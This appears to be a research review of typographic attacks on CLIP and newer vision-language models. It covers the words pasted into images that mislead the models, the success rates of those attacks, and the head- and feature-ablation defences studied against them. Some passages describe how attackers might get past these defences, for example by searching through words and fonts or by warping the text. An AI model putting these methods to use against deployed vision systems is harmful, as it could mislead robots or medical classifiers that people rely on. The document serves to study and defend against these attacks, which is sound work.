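The same method showed that a label based only on a unit's strongest activations can mislead. One unit responds most strongly to flags, country names and other symbols of East Africa or Ghana, but at medium activations, which are far more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

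Goh and colleagues note that their plots show a unit's precision but not its recall. If a unit fails to respond to a rare kind of image that fits its label, those images go unnoticed among the enormous number with activations near zero.

### The finance unit and the piggy bank

OpenAI's main example is unit 1330, the "finance neuron", which responds to pictures of piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". To predict an attack from this, we need to know how the unit affects the output. Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a caption as

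$$\text{logit} \approx \frac{a^{\top} M t}{\|a\|\,\|t\|},$$

where $a$ lists the activations in the penultimate layer, $t$ is the embedding of the caption, and $M$ is a learned matrix. For a fixed caption, $M t$ supplies one weight per unit, like the class weights of an ordinary classifier. The formula ignores how CLIP combines information from different positions in the image, and the researchers themselves call it a somewhat extreme approximation.

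Single units can have a lot of influence. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used only three units per class on average, and its top five predictions included the right ImageNet class 56.4% of the time.

If dollar signs activate the finance unit, and that unit makes the label "piggy bank" more likely, then adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog should move the prediction towards "piggy bank", as happens in OpenAI's example.

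The team began with real objects and handwritten labels. In the most famous case, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod when a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was attached to the fruit. To measure success rates, the team then digitally pasted text into 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, using the same font and the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions each time. They classified the results with a *linear probe*, a set of class weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, with CLIP's image features as input. They counted an attack as successful if the probe ranked the target class first for the altered image but not for the original.

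| Text in the image | Target class | Origin of the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting units | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting units | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | inspecting units | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The best attacks reached a success rate of 97%. In one published example, a photograph of a Chihuahua with "pizza" written on it eight times got a probability of 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

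The two middle rows may understate how often the text misled the model, because ImageNet has classes for other sharks and several other domestic cats. If "meow" made the model label a photograph of a lorry as a tabby, that would count as a failure.

Goh and colleagues don't report a control with meaningless text of the same size. This hardly matters for the success rates, since random letters covering 7% of an image would not make "waste container" the top class out of a thousand in 95% of cases. But a control would be needed to measure how much of the drop in the original class's score comes from the meaning of the words.

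### What the units contributed

Most of these attacks follow from the simpler hypothesis that CLIP recognises written words and treats them as evidence for the class they name. If that hypothesis is right, writing a class's name on an object should make CLIP predict that class, and anyone can test this without inspecting a unit. Goh and colleagues found six of their attack texts ("rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library") in roughly this way, by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked. Only "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs came from inspecting units that seemed sensitive to text.

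Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Stanislav Fort (2021) repeated the attack in *Pixels still beat text*, using only class names. He pasted handwritten stickers onto images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Wrong labels typically changed the prediction, and correct labels raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 87.37% to 100%. Fort could still override any sticker with pixel changes too small to see.

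The article introduces the attack by asking whether handwriting could fool the model, given how strongly its units react to text. Its list of author contributions gives a different order of events. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then tested them, and after finishing that work she investigated how the units respond to rendered dictionary words. The general idea therefore seems to have come from observing the whole model's behavior.

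The units did help with the three texts that are not class names. The simple hypothesis covers these only if it is extended so that a written word is also evidence for things associated with it. That is natural to expect of a model trained on captions, and most people asked for a word that goes with a waste container would probably say "trash". "$$$" is less obvious, so the unit may well have saved some guesswork there, although this was also the least successful attack in the table.

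Testing whether inspecting units gives better attacks would require comparing the words found that way with words people think of from the class name alone, such as "money" or "savings" for the piggy bank. The success rates above can't replace this comparison, because the class names had already been selected in a search for effective ones, and Goh and colleagues don't report how many units they inspected before finding three usable texts.

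Their data also suggest a more distinctive prediction, which they did not test. The unit that responds to waste containers and to "trash" also responds to necklaces. If this unit makes the "trash" attack work, then pasting a necklace into a photograph should raise the score for "waste container". That score would be a better measure than the top prediction, which might still be "necklace". A positive result would be much harder to explain without the unit, because merely reading text would not lead a model to associate necklaces with waste containers.

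It is also unclear whether the piggy-bank attack works through unit 1330. OpenAI describes the attack as forcing the finance neuron to activate, but the researchers changed the image rather than the unit itself, and the dollar signs presumably affect many other units too. In another experiment, they did change units directly. For each emotion they studied, they artificially raised the activation of the unit that seemed to contribute most, using a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. Doing the same with the finance unit would test its effect on the "piggy bank" score. To test whether the attack works through that unit, they would also have to hold it at its value for the unaltered image while the dollar signs are in the picture.

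### Do words and pictures share a representation?

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language-biased image classification* that CLIP does not represent the word "dog" and a picture of a dog in the same way, although the term "multimodal neuron" suggests that it does. They used a test from psychology. People take longer to name a picture when a wrong word is printed on it, and longer still if the word is close in meaning to the picture. This is one reason psychologists believe that words and pictures activate shared representations in people.

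Lemesle and colleagues printed each of 150 words on each of 274 images, 41,100 combinations in all. Twelve of the words were broad categories such as "animal", and 138 were more specific. They then counted how often the word changed CLIP's answer:

| Printed word | Choosing among broad categories | Choosing among specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

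CLIP often changed its answer even when the printed word was not one of the options, and some of the new answers were related in meaning to the word, so CLIP does more than match spellings. But it changed its answer equally often whether or not the word was close in meaning to the original answer. The same was true of other CLIP image encoders, including RN50x4.

This is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it looks. Suppose the word "dog" on a photograph of a cat activates the same units as a picture of a dog. Some of those units will respond to pets or animals in general and also support "cat", so the word raises the score for "dog" less relative to "cat" than it would relative to "sofa". But the scores for "dog" and "cat" were probably closer before the word was added. These two effects could roughly cancel.

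In a second analysis, Lemesle and colleagues measured how similar CLIP's representations of different images were, with and without a printed word. Adding any word made all the representations more similar, but they still clustered by category, and "animal" had no special effect on pictures of animals. This is again roughly what one would see if each word shifted every image's embedding by a fixed amount, whether or not pictures of animals use the same direction.

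Written words and visual concepts can also share only part of their representation. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found a deep-rooted correlation between written words and the corresponding visual concepts in the image encoder. They also showed that a linear projection can separate the two, as *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) notes. Goh and colleagues found some units that respond to bits of spelling, such as "-ing", and others that respond to meaning. An attack could use either kind of unit, or both.

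### Is it a mistake?

Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to describing CLIP as thinking that the apple is an iPod. CLIP has to complete a caption with a single class name, and the image contains both an apple and the word "iPod". The model may well represent both but have no way to express this. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied to Shah with examples in which better captions greatly reduced the errors.

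Lemesle and colleagues' results partly support this. With the ordinary caption, a specific word changed CLIP's choice among specific categories 74.0% of the time. The caption "a red word label over a picture of a X" lowered this only to 66.2%, but a caption that also stated which word was in the picture lowered it to 34.9%. With that caption, broad words, which were not among the options, changed the choice about as often (35.3%). So once the caption states the word, it seems to make little difference whether the word is a possible answer. The remaining effect may have more to do with red letters across the middle of the picture than with what they spell.

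The objection does not apply to the 95.4% for "trash", because Goh and colleagues measured that figure with a linear probe, which uses no captions. The probe had learned from photographs with correct object labels, and it still predicted the written word. CLIP's features might contain the right answer in a form this probe had not learned to use.

If the finance unit works as described, dollar signs should raise the score for "piggy bank" even when a person would consider that answer reasonable. Whether we call the result a mistake therefore matters little for testing the interpretation.

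### The Stroop test

Goh and colleagues compared their attack with the *Stroop effect*, in which people name the colour of ink more slowly and make more errors when the ink spells the name of another colour. CLIP doesn't take longer on harder images, but it makes very many errors when a written word conflicts with the object shown.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured this more thoroughly, using ten colour words in ten colours of ink. CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer, similar model, both performed almost perfectly when the word and ink agreed, but failed to identify the ink when they disagreed. On a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds, brightness and positions, CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink 15.9%.

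Multimodal neurons explain only part of this. Goh and colleagues describe a unit that responds to the colour yellow and also to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". If the word "yellow" appears in blue ink, both this unit and any unit for blue should activate, which would explain why the word and the colour compete. But the word nearly always determines CLIP's answer, so written words must have a stronger effect than colours, either on the units or later in the network.

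*Large vision-language models*, which can answer questions about an image, do better than CLIP. They pass the output of an image encoder, often one like CLIP's, to a language model, which writes the answer. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that conflicts between text and image lowered accuracy across the models tested. On the Stroop tasks, however, 37 of 43 models were about equally good at naming the word and the colour, and only four strongly favoured the word.

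### Newer models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a handwritten sticky note with an unrelated word. This was the largest set of real typographic attacks at the time. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word. For comparison, the researchers copied each photograph and painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The note still hides the same part of the scene in the copy, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

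The writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The accuracy of RN50x4, the model Goh and colleagues had studied, fell from 98.2% to 32.9%, so it chose the written word about two times out of three.

Training data made a large difference. The OpenCLIP project trained ten models with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) on different collections of images and captions, and they scored between 68% and 92% under attack. OpenAI's version scored 40%. SigLIP models trained on the WebLI collection scored between 81% and 90%, and other SigLIP models scored between 72% and 78%. Model size had no noticeable effect.

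Writing on the objects did not reduce the accuracy of some models. One trained on a medium-sized dataset scored 89.2% without the writing and 90.8% with it. Models trained on even less data were also unaffected, though they were worse at recognising the objects. These models had probably never learned to read handwriting, which fits the simple hypothesis well, since writing should not mislead a model that can't read it.

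The weakness persists in CLIP and in systems built on it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five CLIP variants in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They intervened on the components that carry information about written text, which improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) extends the attack to household robots that use CLIP.

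Large vision-language models vary widely in how much the words in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs mislead them. GPT-4o lost 2.7 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lost 47.1. Factors other than the image encoder also affect the results. Two versions of LLaVA 1.6 use the same CLIP encoder, but the one with the larger language model scored 84.8% under attack and the smaller one 58.0%. When the researchers trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that was much less susceptible by itself, the model did no better than the original. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question didn't help either.

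High scores on sticky notes with unrelated words don't guarantee robustness to better-chosen text. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on three sets of attacks. Besides the sticky notes, they used SceneTAP, in which a language model plans text that fits the scene, and a set based on Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues' *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), in which a vision-language model writes the misleading text itself. The table gives accuracy under attack:

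| Model | Handwritten notes | SceneTAP | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The last column reflects harder questions as well as the effect of the text, because the options in Qraitem and colleagues' test include several wrong classes picked for being deceptive. On a mixed sample from all three sets, two of the models averaged 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

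Lu and colleagues used the same mixed sample to test which properties of the text mislead these models. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or scrambling the letters, raised accuracy to 86.6%. The models therefore respond mainly to what the text means.

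They also found that a word has little effect if it has nothing to do with the question, even when it fits the picture. This limits what we can predict by interpreting the image encoder. A CLIP unit's response to "$$$" depends only on the image, but the same dollar signs might mislead a question-answering model about an object's price and not about its colour.

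## Disabling the parts of CLIP that read text

An attack's success rate measures how often a written word misleads CLIP, but many mechanisms could produce the same rate. To test whether an attack works through a particular component, researchers can disable that component and repeat the attack. If the attack depends on the component, CLIP should name the real object again. If the component handles little besides text, CLIP should also recognise ordinary photographs about as well as before.

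Both results are needed, because a badly damaged model wouldn't name the written word either. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 ran this kind of test on CLIP, mainly to defend it.

### How a written word reaches the image embedding

All four studies used CLIP models whose image encoder is a *vision transformer*. The encoder cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a *class token*, which starts the same for every image and becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has a block of neurons, which processes each token separately, and several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens.

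For a single head, let $v_j$ be the information it takes from token $j$, and $A_j$ the weight that the class token gives to token $j$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for the class token is

$$o = \sum_j A_j v_j,$$

which the model multiplies by one more matrix and adds to the class token.

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so a word written on some of the patches can affect the class token only through them. An experiment is needed to find out whether a few heads carry most of the attack's effect, and whether CLIP can recognise objects without those heads.

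Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where information about a printed word enters CLIP's class token. They printed the name of a wrong class on ImageNet photographs and trained linear classifiers to identify the object or the word from the class token at each layer of several OpenCLIP models. Accuracy for the object improved gradually across the layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer. Attention raised accuracy for the word and the MLP blocks tended to lower it, so the researchers searched only the attention heads for the components responsible.

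### Heads that attend to text

To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention landed there. The score of a head is

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_j(x)}{\sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_j(x)},$$

the share of its attention to patches that falls on text, added up over all images $x$. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network.

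The method then goes down the ranking and tests the effect of switching off each head, which means setting its contribution to the class token to zero without changing its contribution to the patches. It keeps a head on the list if switching it off improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point, or when switching off heads has failed to help ten times in a row.

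The resulting lists ranged from 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B to 29 of 288 in ViT-L. Switching off these heads raised accuracy on ImageNet images with wrong labels written on them by 17 to 22 percentage points across five models. It also raised accuracy on photographs of real sticky notes, which were not used to choose the heads. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images changed by less than a point, and the largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%.

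Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. In ViT-B's highest-scoring head, the class token attended more to the patches when an image contained text, and more to itself otherwise. Some ordinary photographs that seemed to be exceptions turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. The researchers fixed the class token's attention to itself in the selected heads at a value $\alpha$, and scaled the rest to add up to $1-\alpha$. The attack became weaker as $\alpha$ rose and stronger as it fell. This is better evidence than a single ablation, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to shift the attack's strength in both directions.

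### Removing features from the last layer

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed SAE features instead of heads. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on ViT-B/32, and for typographic attacks they used only the last layer. Let $D_T$ be a set of images with misleading words and $D_{\bar T}$ the same images without them. They selected the features

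$$F = \{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{D_T}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar T}}[f_j] + \tau \,\},$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $\tau$, which they set to 1, is the minimum difference between the two averages. They then added every feature whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected.

This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on a set of sticky-note photographs collected by Materzyńska and colleagues. Accuracy rose less on two other sets, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%, and fell by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet.

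Because the selection compares each image with a copy that differs only in the added text, these features must respond to something about the text. However, Joseph and colleagues did not report how setting 495 random features, or the original coordinates of the same layer, to zero affects the attacks. They ran such controls on two other tasks, including one where CLIP had to recognise the gender of celebrities regardless of hair colour. In that task, removing features for blond hair raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing random features made almost no difference. These controls make it more plausible that the method finds the right features, but they don't show how specific the effect on text is.

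Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, estimated the contribution of each SAE feature to a particular prediction. If $y$ is the similarity between the image and a caption, and $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, the contribution is

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

The approximation needs only one gradient calculation for all the features. Across several CLIP models, they found hundreds of features that contributed to predictions in unexpected ways, some because they responded to text in the image. This fits Joseph and colleagues' result, though estimating each feature's effect separately can miss the combined effect of removing hundreds.

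### Finding text heads without class labels

A head can give a lot of attention to text and still move little information from it. Two 2026 papers by the same group therefore scored heads by both. Take any direction $u$ in the space of a head's outputs. The output has the strength $F(u) = o \cdot u$ along it, and giving more attention to patch $j$ changes this strength at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j \cdot u - F(u)),$$

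where $s_j$ is the attention score before the model converts scores into weights. The *mask attribution score* (MAS) of a region is the average of this rate over its patches, with negative values counted as zero. Comparing the patches that contain text with those that don't gives the *normalised text attribution score*:

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{\text{MAS}_{\text{text}}}{\text{MAS}_{\text{text}} + \text{MAS}_{\text{other}}}.$$

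It is 0.5 if text patches and other patches matter equally, and close to 1 if almost only the text matters.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (July 2026) chose the directions $u$ at random in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They argue that with enough random directions, some will lie close to a direction that the head uses for text. But the score averages over all the directions, and it can work even if none of them corresponds to a concept. For random directions, the average positive rate is proportional to $A_j \|v_j - o\|$, the attention to a patch multiplied by how much that patch's information differs from the head's output. The published score takes the ratio for each direction before averaging, so it measures this only approximately. Still, this suggests that the method finds heads that move distinctive information from text patches, without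 identifying any concept.

The method needs only 1,280 images with added text and takes less than a minute per model. It examines the last fifth of the layers and selects heads whose score is at least one standard deviation above their layer's average. It then applies Hufe and colleagues' intervention with $\alpha = 1$, so the class token gets no information from the patches through these heads.

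In the November paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned ones. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to exactly one head. This made a second score possible, which needs no added text at all. The *Clarity Score* of a feature $c$ is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$ of the images that activate it:

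$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{e_i \cdot e_k}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_k\|}.$$

A shop sign, a book cover and a watermark might all activate a feature for lettering, though they look less alike than the images that activate a feature for mallards. This low similarity gives the lettering feature a low Clarity Score, so heads whose features have unusually low scores are candidates for text heads.

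The score is less reliable when the images used for scoring contain only a few different words, because CLIP places pictures with the same word close together and text features start to look like features for objects. With five words, the correlation between the ranking of heads and their measured effects in ViT-B/16 fell from 0.61 to 0.17. The correlation stayed normal when Liu and colleagues measured similarity with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions.

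The table compares accuracy gains in percentage points. The November row uses the Clarity Score. The figures for attention heads are averages over five OpenCLIP models, and those for SAE features come from one model.

| Study | Removed components | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufe and colleagues | heads, by attention | +13.5 | +19.4 | +17.8 | −0.2 |
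| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features | +6 | +25 | +4 | −0.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, July | heads, by random directions | +16.5 | +27.3 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, November | heads, by learned features | +14.8 | +36.8 | +15.8 | −1.0 |

The differences between the last two rows may not mean much. RTA-100 has 1,000 images, but the other two attack sets have fewer than 200 each, and the studies report somewhat different starting accuracies for the same models.

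The 46.9-point gain reported in the November paper is for one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The reported loss of at most 1% on ordinary images is an average, and the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.4 points by switching a head off only when its output for the image was unusually large, but this also reduced the model's gain on the same photographs from 40.6 to 31.9 points.

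### Would other heads have done as well?

Every effect of the text has to pass through some heads, so removing enough heads at random should sometimes help too. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the selected set. On ImageNet images with added text, removing the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, while removing the selected sets raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Removing the random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average.

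So the choice of heads matters, but results varied widely among the random sets. The best of the 20 gained between 11.7 and 16.5 points, depending on the model, and for ViT-bigG/14 it came within 0.2 points of the selected set. Some of the random sets probably included several of the important heads.

The learned dictionaries seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues also switched off each head alone and compared the measured effects with several rankings of the heads. A ranking by gradients, which uses no dictionary, correlated with the effects at 0.65 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. Of the rankings that use the dictionaries, nTAS reached 0.57 and 0.35, and the Clarity Score 0.71 and 0.40. The dictionaries are therefore useful mainly when no images with added text are available. Scores with correlations of about 0.4 also predict a head's effect only roughly.

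### Why recovery is incomplete

Even after the intervention, the models often classify an image by the written word rather than the object pictured. In the July study, ViT-L/14 classified 47.8% of Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs as the written word before the intervention and 31.1% afterwards. For ViT-H/14 on RTA-100, the figure fell from 42.0% to 14.4%.

We can't expect accuracy to return to its level on ordinary images, because the writing also covers part of the picture. Hufe and colleagues report a better comparison, although they included it as a rival defence. They used a text detector to find the writing and blurred it before giving the image to CLIP:

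| Model | With misleading text | Text heads off | Text blurred | Share of the blur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 92% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 88% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 82% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 67% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 88% |

The last column shows the gain in accuracy from switching off the selected heads divided by the gain from blurring the text. This roughly estimates how much of the attack's effect depends on those heads. The detector may miss some of the text, which would make the estimate too high, and accuracy reflects only changes in the top answer. Still, the results suggest that a small fraction of the heads accounts for most of the attack's effect, and that an appreciable part of the effect doesn't depend on them.

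Some of the remaining signal may go through heads that the search left out. In the July study, three thresholds selected 4, 15 and 24 heads in ViT-H/14, and accuracy on RTA-100 was 66.5%, 76.3% and 75.9%, compared with 53.4% without intervention. Disabling four heads produced more than half of the gain, and going from 15 to 24 added nothing. If other heads carry the remaining signal, they aren't the ones that the selection score ranks next.

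Different heads also seem to process different words. In two attacks on ViT-B/16 that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, one head in layer 10 took information from the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but not from "pot" on a picture of a melon. A head in layer 11 captured "pot" well but "cauliflower" only partly. When several heads can process the same word, switching off one of them may have little effect even if it contributed to the attack, because the others still supply the word. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was uninvolved.

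Hufe and colleagues' intervention leaves the text in the patch tokens, which CLIP doesn't use in the final step of ordinary classification. Many large vision-language models pass these tokens to the language model, so Hufe and colleagues warn that the defence might help such systems less.

The November study tested this by setting the selected heads' outputs to zero for all tokens and asking multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. On the easiest attacks, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 49.9% to 52.3%, still far below its 94.6% on images without the misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, and InternVL3.5-8B's hardly changed. In Gemma 3, disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads worked equally well on the two easier sets of attacks, and disabling the selected heads worked slightly better only on the hardest set.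 These results provide little evidence that the attack depends on a few heads of the image encoder in these models.

### Defences that don't locate the cause

A defence can succeed without acting on the mechanism behind the attack. Azuma and Matsui's *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes a method that inserts a learned token before the class name in each caption and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. In the November comparison, this raised average accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 45.6% to 67.8%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. The method doesn't change the image embedding, so the embedding must still have contained usable information about the object. The gain doesn't show which part of the image encoder processes text. Lu and colleagues' defence for question-answering models doesn't show this either. It edits the misleading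 text in the image and needs no access to the model's internals.

Even an intervention on a model's internals can be misleading. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied a handful of neurons in vision transformers that produce tokens with extremely large values, usually on plain background. These tokens lose the information about their own patch and store information about the whole image. Moving the neurons' activity onto the patches containing misleading text improved robustness to the attack by 43%.

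These neurons don't detect text. Moving their activity to a patch stops the attack by overwriting whatever the patch contained, so it would presumably hide a picture of a dog just as well. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered one CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Someone who saw only that changing these neurons stops the attack might conclude that the neurons were responsible for it.

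It therefore matters what replaces the component's normal activity. For a test of mediation, the best replacement is the value the component has on the same photograph without the text, as in the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues. The four studies instead set components to zero or redirected attention, which also removes anything the components do on ordinary images. Classification got only slightly worse on those images, which suggests that the components contribute little to it there. Still, using the value from the photograph without text would have been easy, since several of the attack sets consist of ordinary photographs with words added.

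### Reading in general or this particular attack

The selected heads seem to be involved in every kind of reading. Hufe and colleagues tested their modified models on IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words, by having each model choose the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. Across all the models and both list lengths, accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 percentage points. The researchers accept this loss as a trade-off of the defence and advise against using the modified models where text recognition is useful. Liu and colleagues don't measure this loss in either of their two papers.

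The heads respond more to the form of writing than to its content. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the nTAS ranking of the heads barely changed in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even the ranking from a plain border partly predicted the heads' effects, so some of that model's "text heads" may just attend to the edges of the picture.

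But Lu and colleagues found that scrambled text hardly misleads newer vision-language models. If the same is true of CLIP, then the attack needs attention to letter shapes, but that attention doesn't explain why only some words work. That must depend on the information the heads move. The dictionaries provide some evidence for this. When the scoring images contained 100 different words, 69% of the text features in one layer of ViT-B/16 had a single word that appeared on at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most.

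The interventions therefore support the fairly general claim that much of the influence of written words on CLIP passes through a small set of late heads. They can't distinguish an attack that names the target class from one that relies on an association, such as "trash" for a waste container, because switching off the heads stops both at an early stage.

It's also unclear how well the modified models would resist an attacker who knows about the defence. Hufe and colleagues say they couldn't test this because nobody can optimise written text with gradients. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as Goh and colleagues searched for effective class names. Liu and colleagues suggest that extreme warping or very low contrast might get text past the selected heads.

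### What this means for the neuron account

Goh and colleagues attributed typographic attacks to individual neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. The four later studies neither confirm nor refute this. They used transformers, whereas Goh and colleagues worked mainly on RN50x4, a convolutional network. None of the four switched off a neuron such as the finance unit, and the studies of attention heads couldn't have found one because they excluded neurons from the search.

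Explanations based on heads, neurons and SAE features can also be compatible. Heads move information about the word to the class token, and neurons or SAE features in later layers might represent that information. Interrupting the process at either stage would stop the attack. If a transformer had a finance neuron that mediated the dollar-sign attack, switching off the text heads would still stop it, because the neuron would no longer receive information about the dollar signs.

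The results are evidence against a simple version of the account, in which a single neuron is responsible for the whole effect of text. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features, and Hufe and colleagues removed between 8 and 29 attention heads. But these interventions were meant to stop attacks with any word, and an attack with one particular word might depend on far fewer components.

Joseph and colleagues compared SAE features with the original coordinates of a layer, which they call neurons. They raised the activation of each one and recorded which words from a vocabulary of 5,000 became much more probable. A quarter of the features reached about 550 words, and a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. But there were 64 times as many features as neurons, and a similar share of each could be steered. Features reached more concepts mostly because there were more of them, so we can't tell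 from this comparison whether an attack works through features or neurons.

Hernandez and colleagues' experiment is still the closest thing to a test of text neurons. Removing 13 text units recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to misleading labels. Their classifier was trained on images with printed class names, though, so it may depend more on a few text units than CLIP does.

A better test would be to hold the finance unit at its normal value during two attacks, one using dollar signs and the other using the word "iPod". If Goh and colleagues are right, this should weaken the dollar-sign attack and leave the "iPod" attack unchanged. If both attacks weakened, either the unit would be involved in reading generally or the intervention would have damaged something else. If neither attack weakened, the result would be harder to interpret, because other units might carry the same information.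 In addition, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that neither a neuron's direct effect on the output nor its overall effect captures what it does in CLIP.

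## Neuron-guided images compared with images made without the neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues compared neuron-guided attacks on CLIP with attacks made without the neurons. They described individual neurons in words, had a text-to-image model draw scenes based on those words, and counted how often CLIP misclassified the images. They then repeated the procedure with words from other sources. Nobody made this kind of comparison for the igloo and dollar-sign attacks.

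### What a neuron adds through later attention heads

A neuron in a vision transformer has an activation $p_i$ on each token $i$. It adds the vector $p_i w$ to that token, where $w$ is the same for every token and image. After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token by a matrix $P$ to get the image embedding.

The neuron affects the embedding most directly by adding to the class token, which contributes $p_0 P w$ to the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the *first-order* or direct effect. In CLIP, the first-order effect of a whole layer of neurons is nearly the same for every image, so it can't explain why CLIP assigns two images to different classes.

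Ablation measures a neuron's combined effect on the embedding through every route. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with its average and measures how the embedding changes. As with CLIP's text heads, ablating a single neuron may have little effect, because many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for a missing contribution (*self-repair*).

The *second-order effect* follows the neuron's contribution through the later attention heads to the class token, and from there to the embedding. Suppose head $h$ gives token $i$ the attention weight $a_i^h$ and multiplies the token by a matrix $W^h$. The sum over all heads in later layers is

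$$\phi(I) = \sum_h \Big(\sum_i p_i(I)\, a_i^h(I)\Big)\, P W^h w.$$

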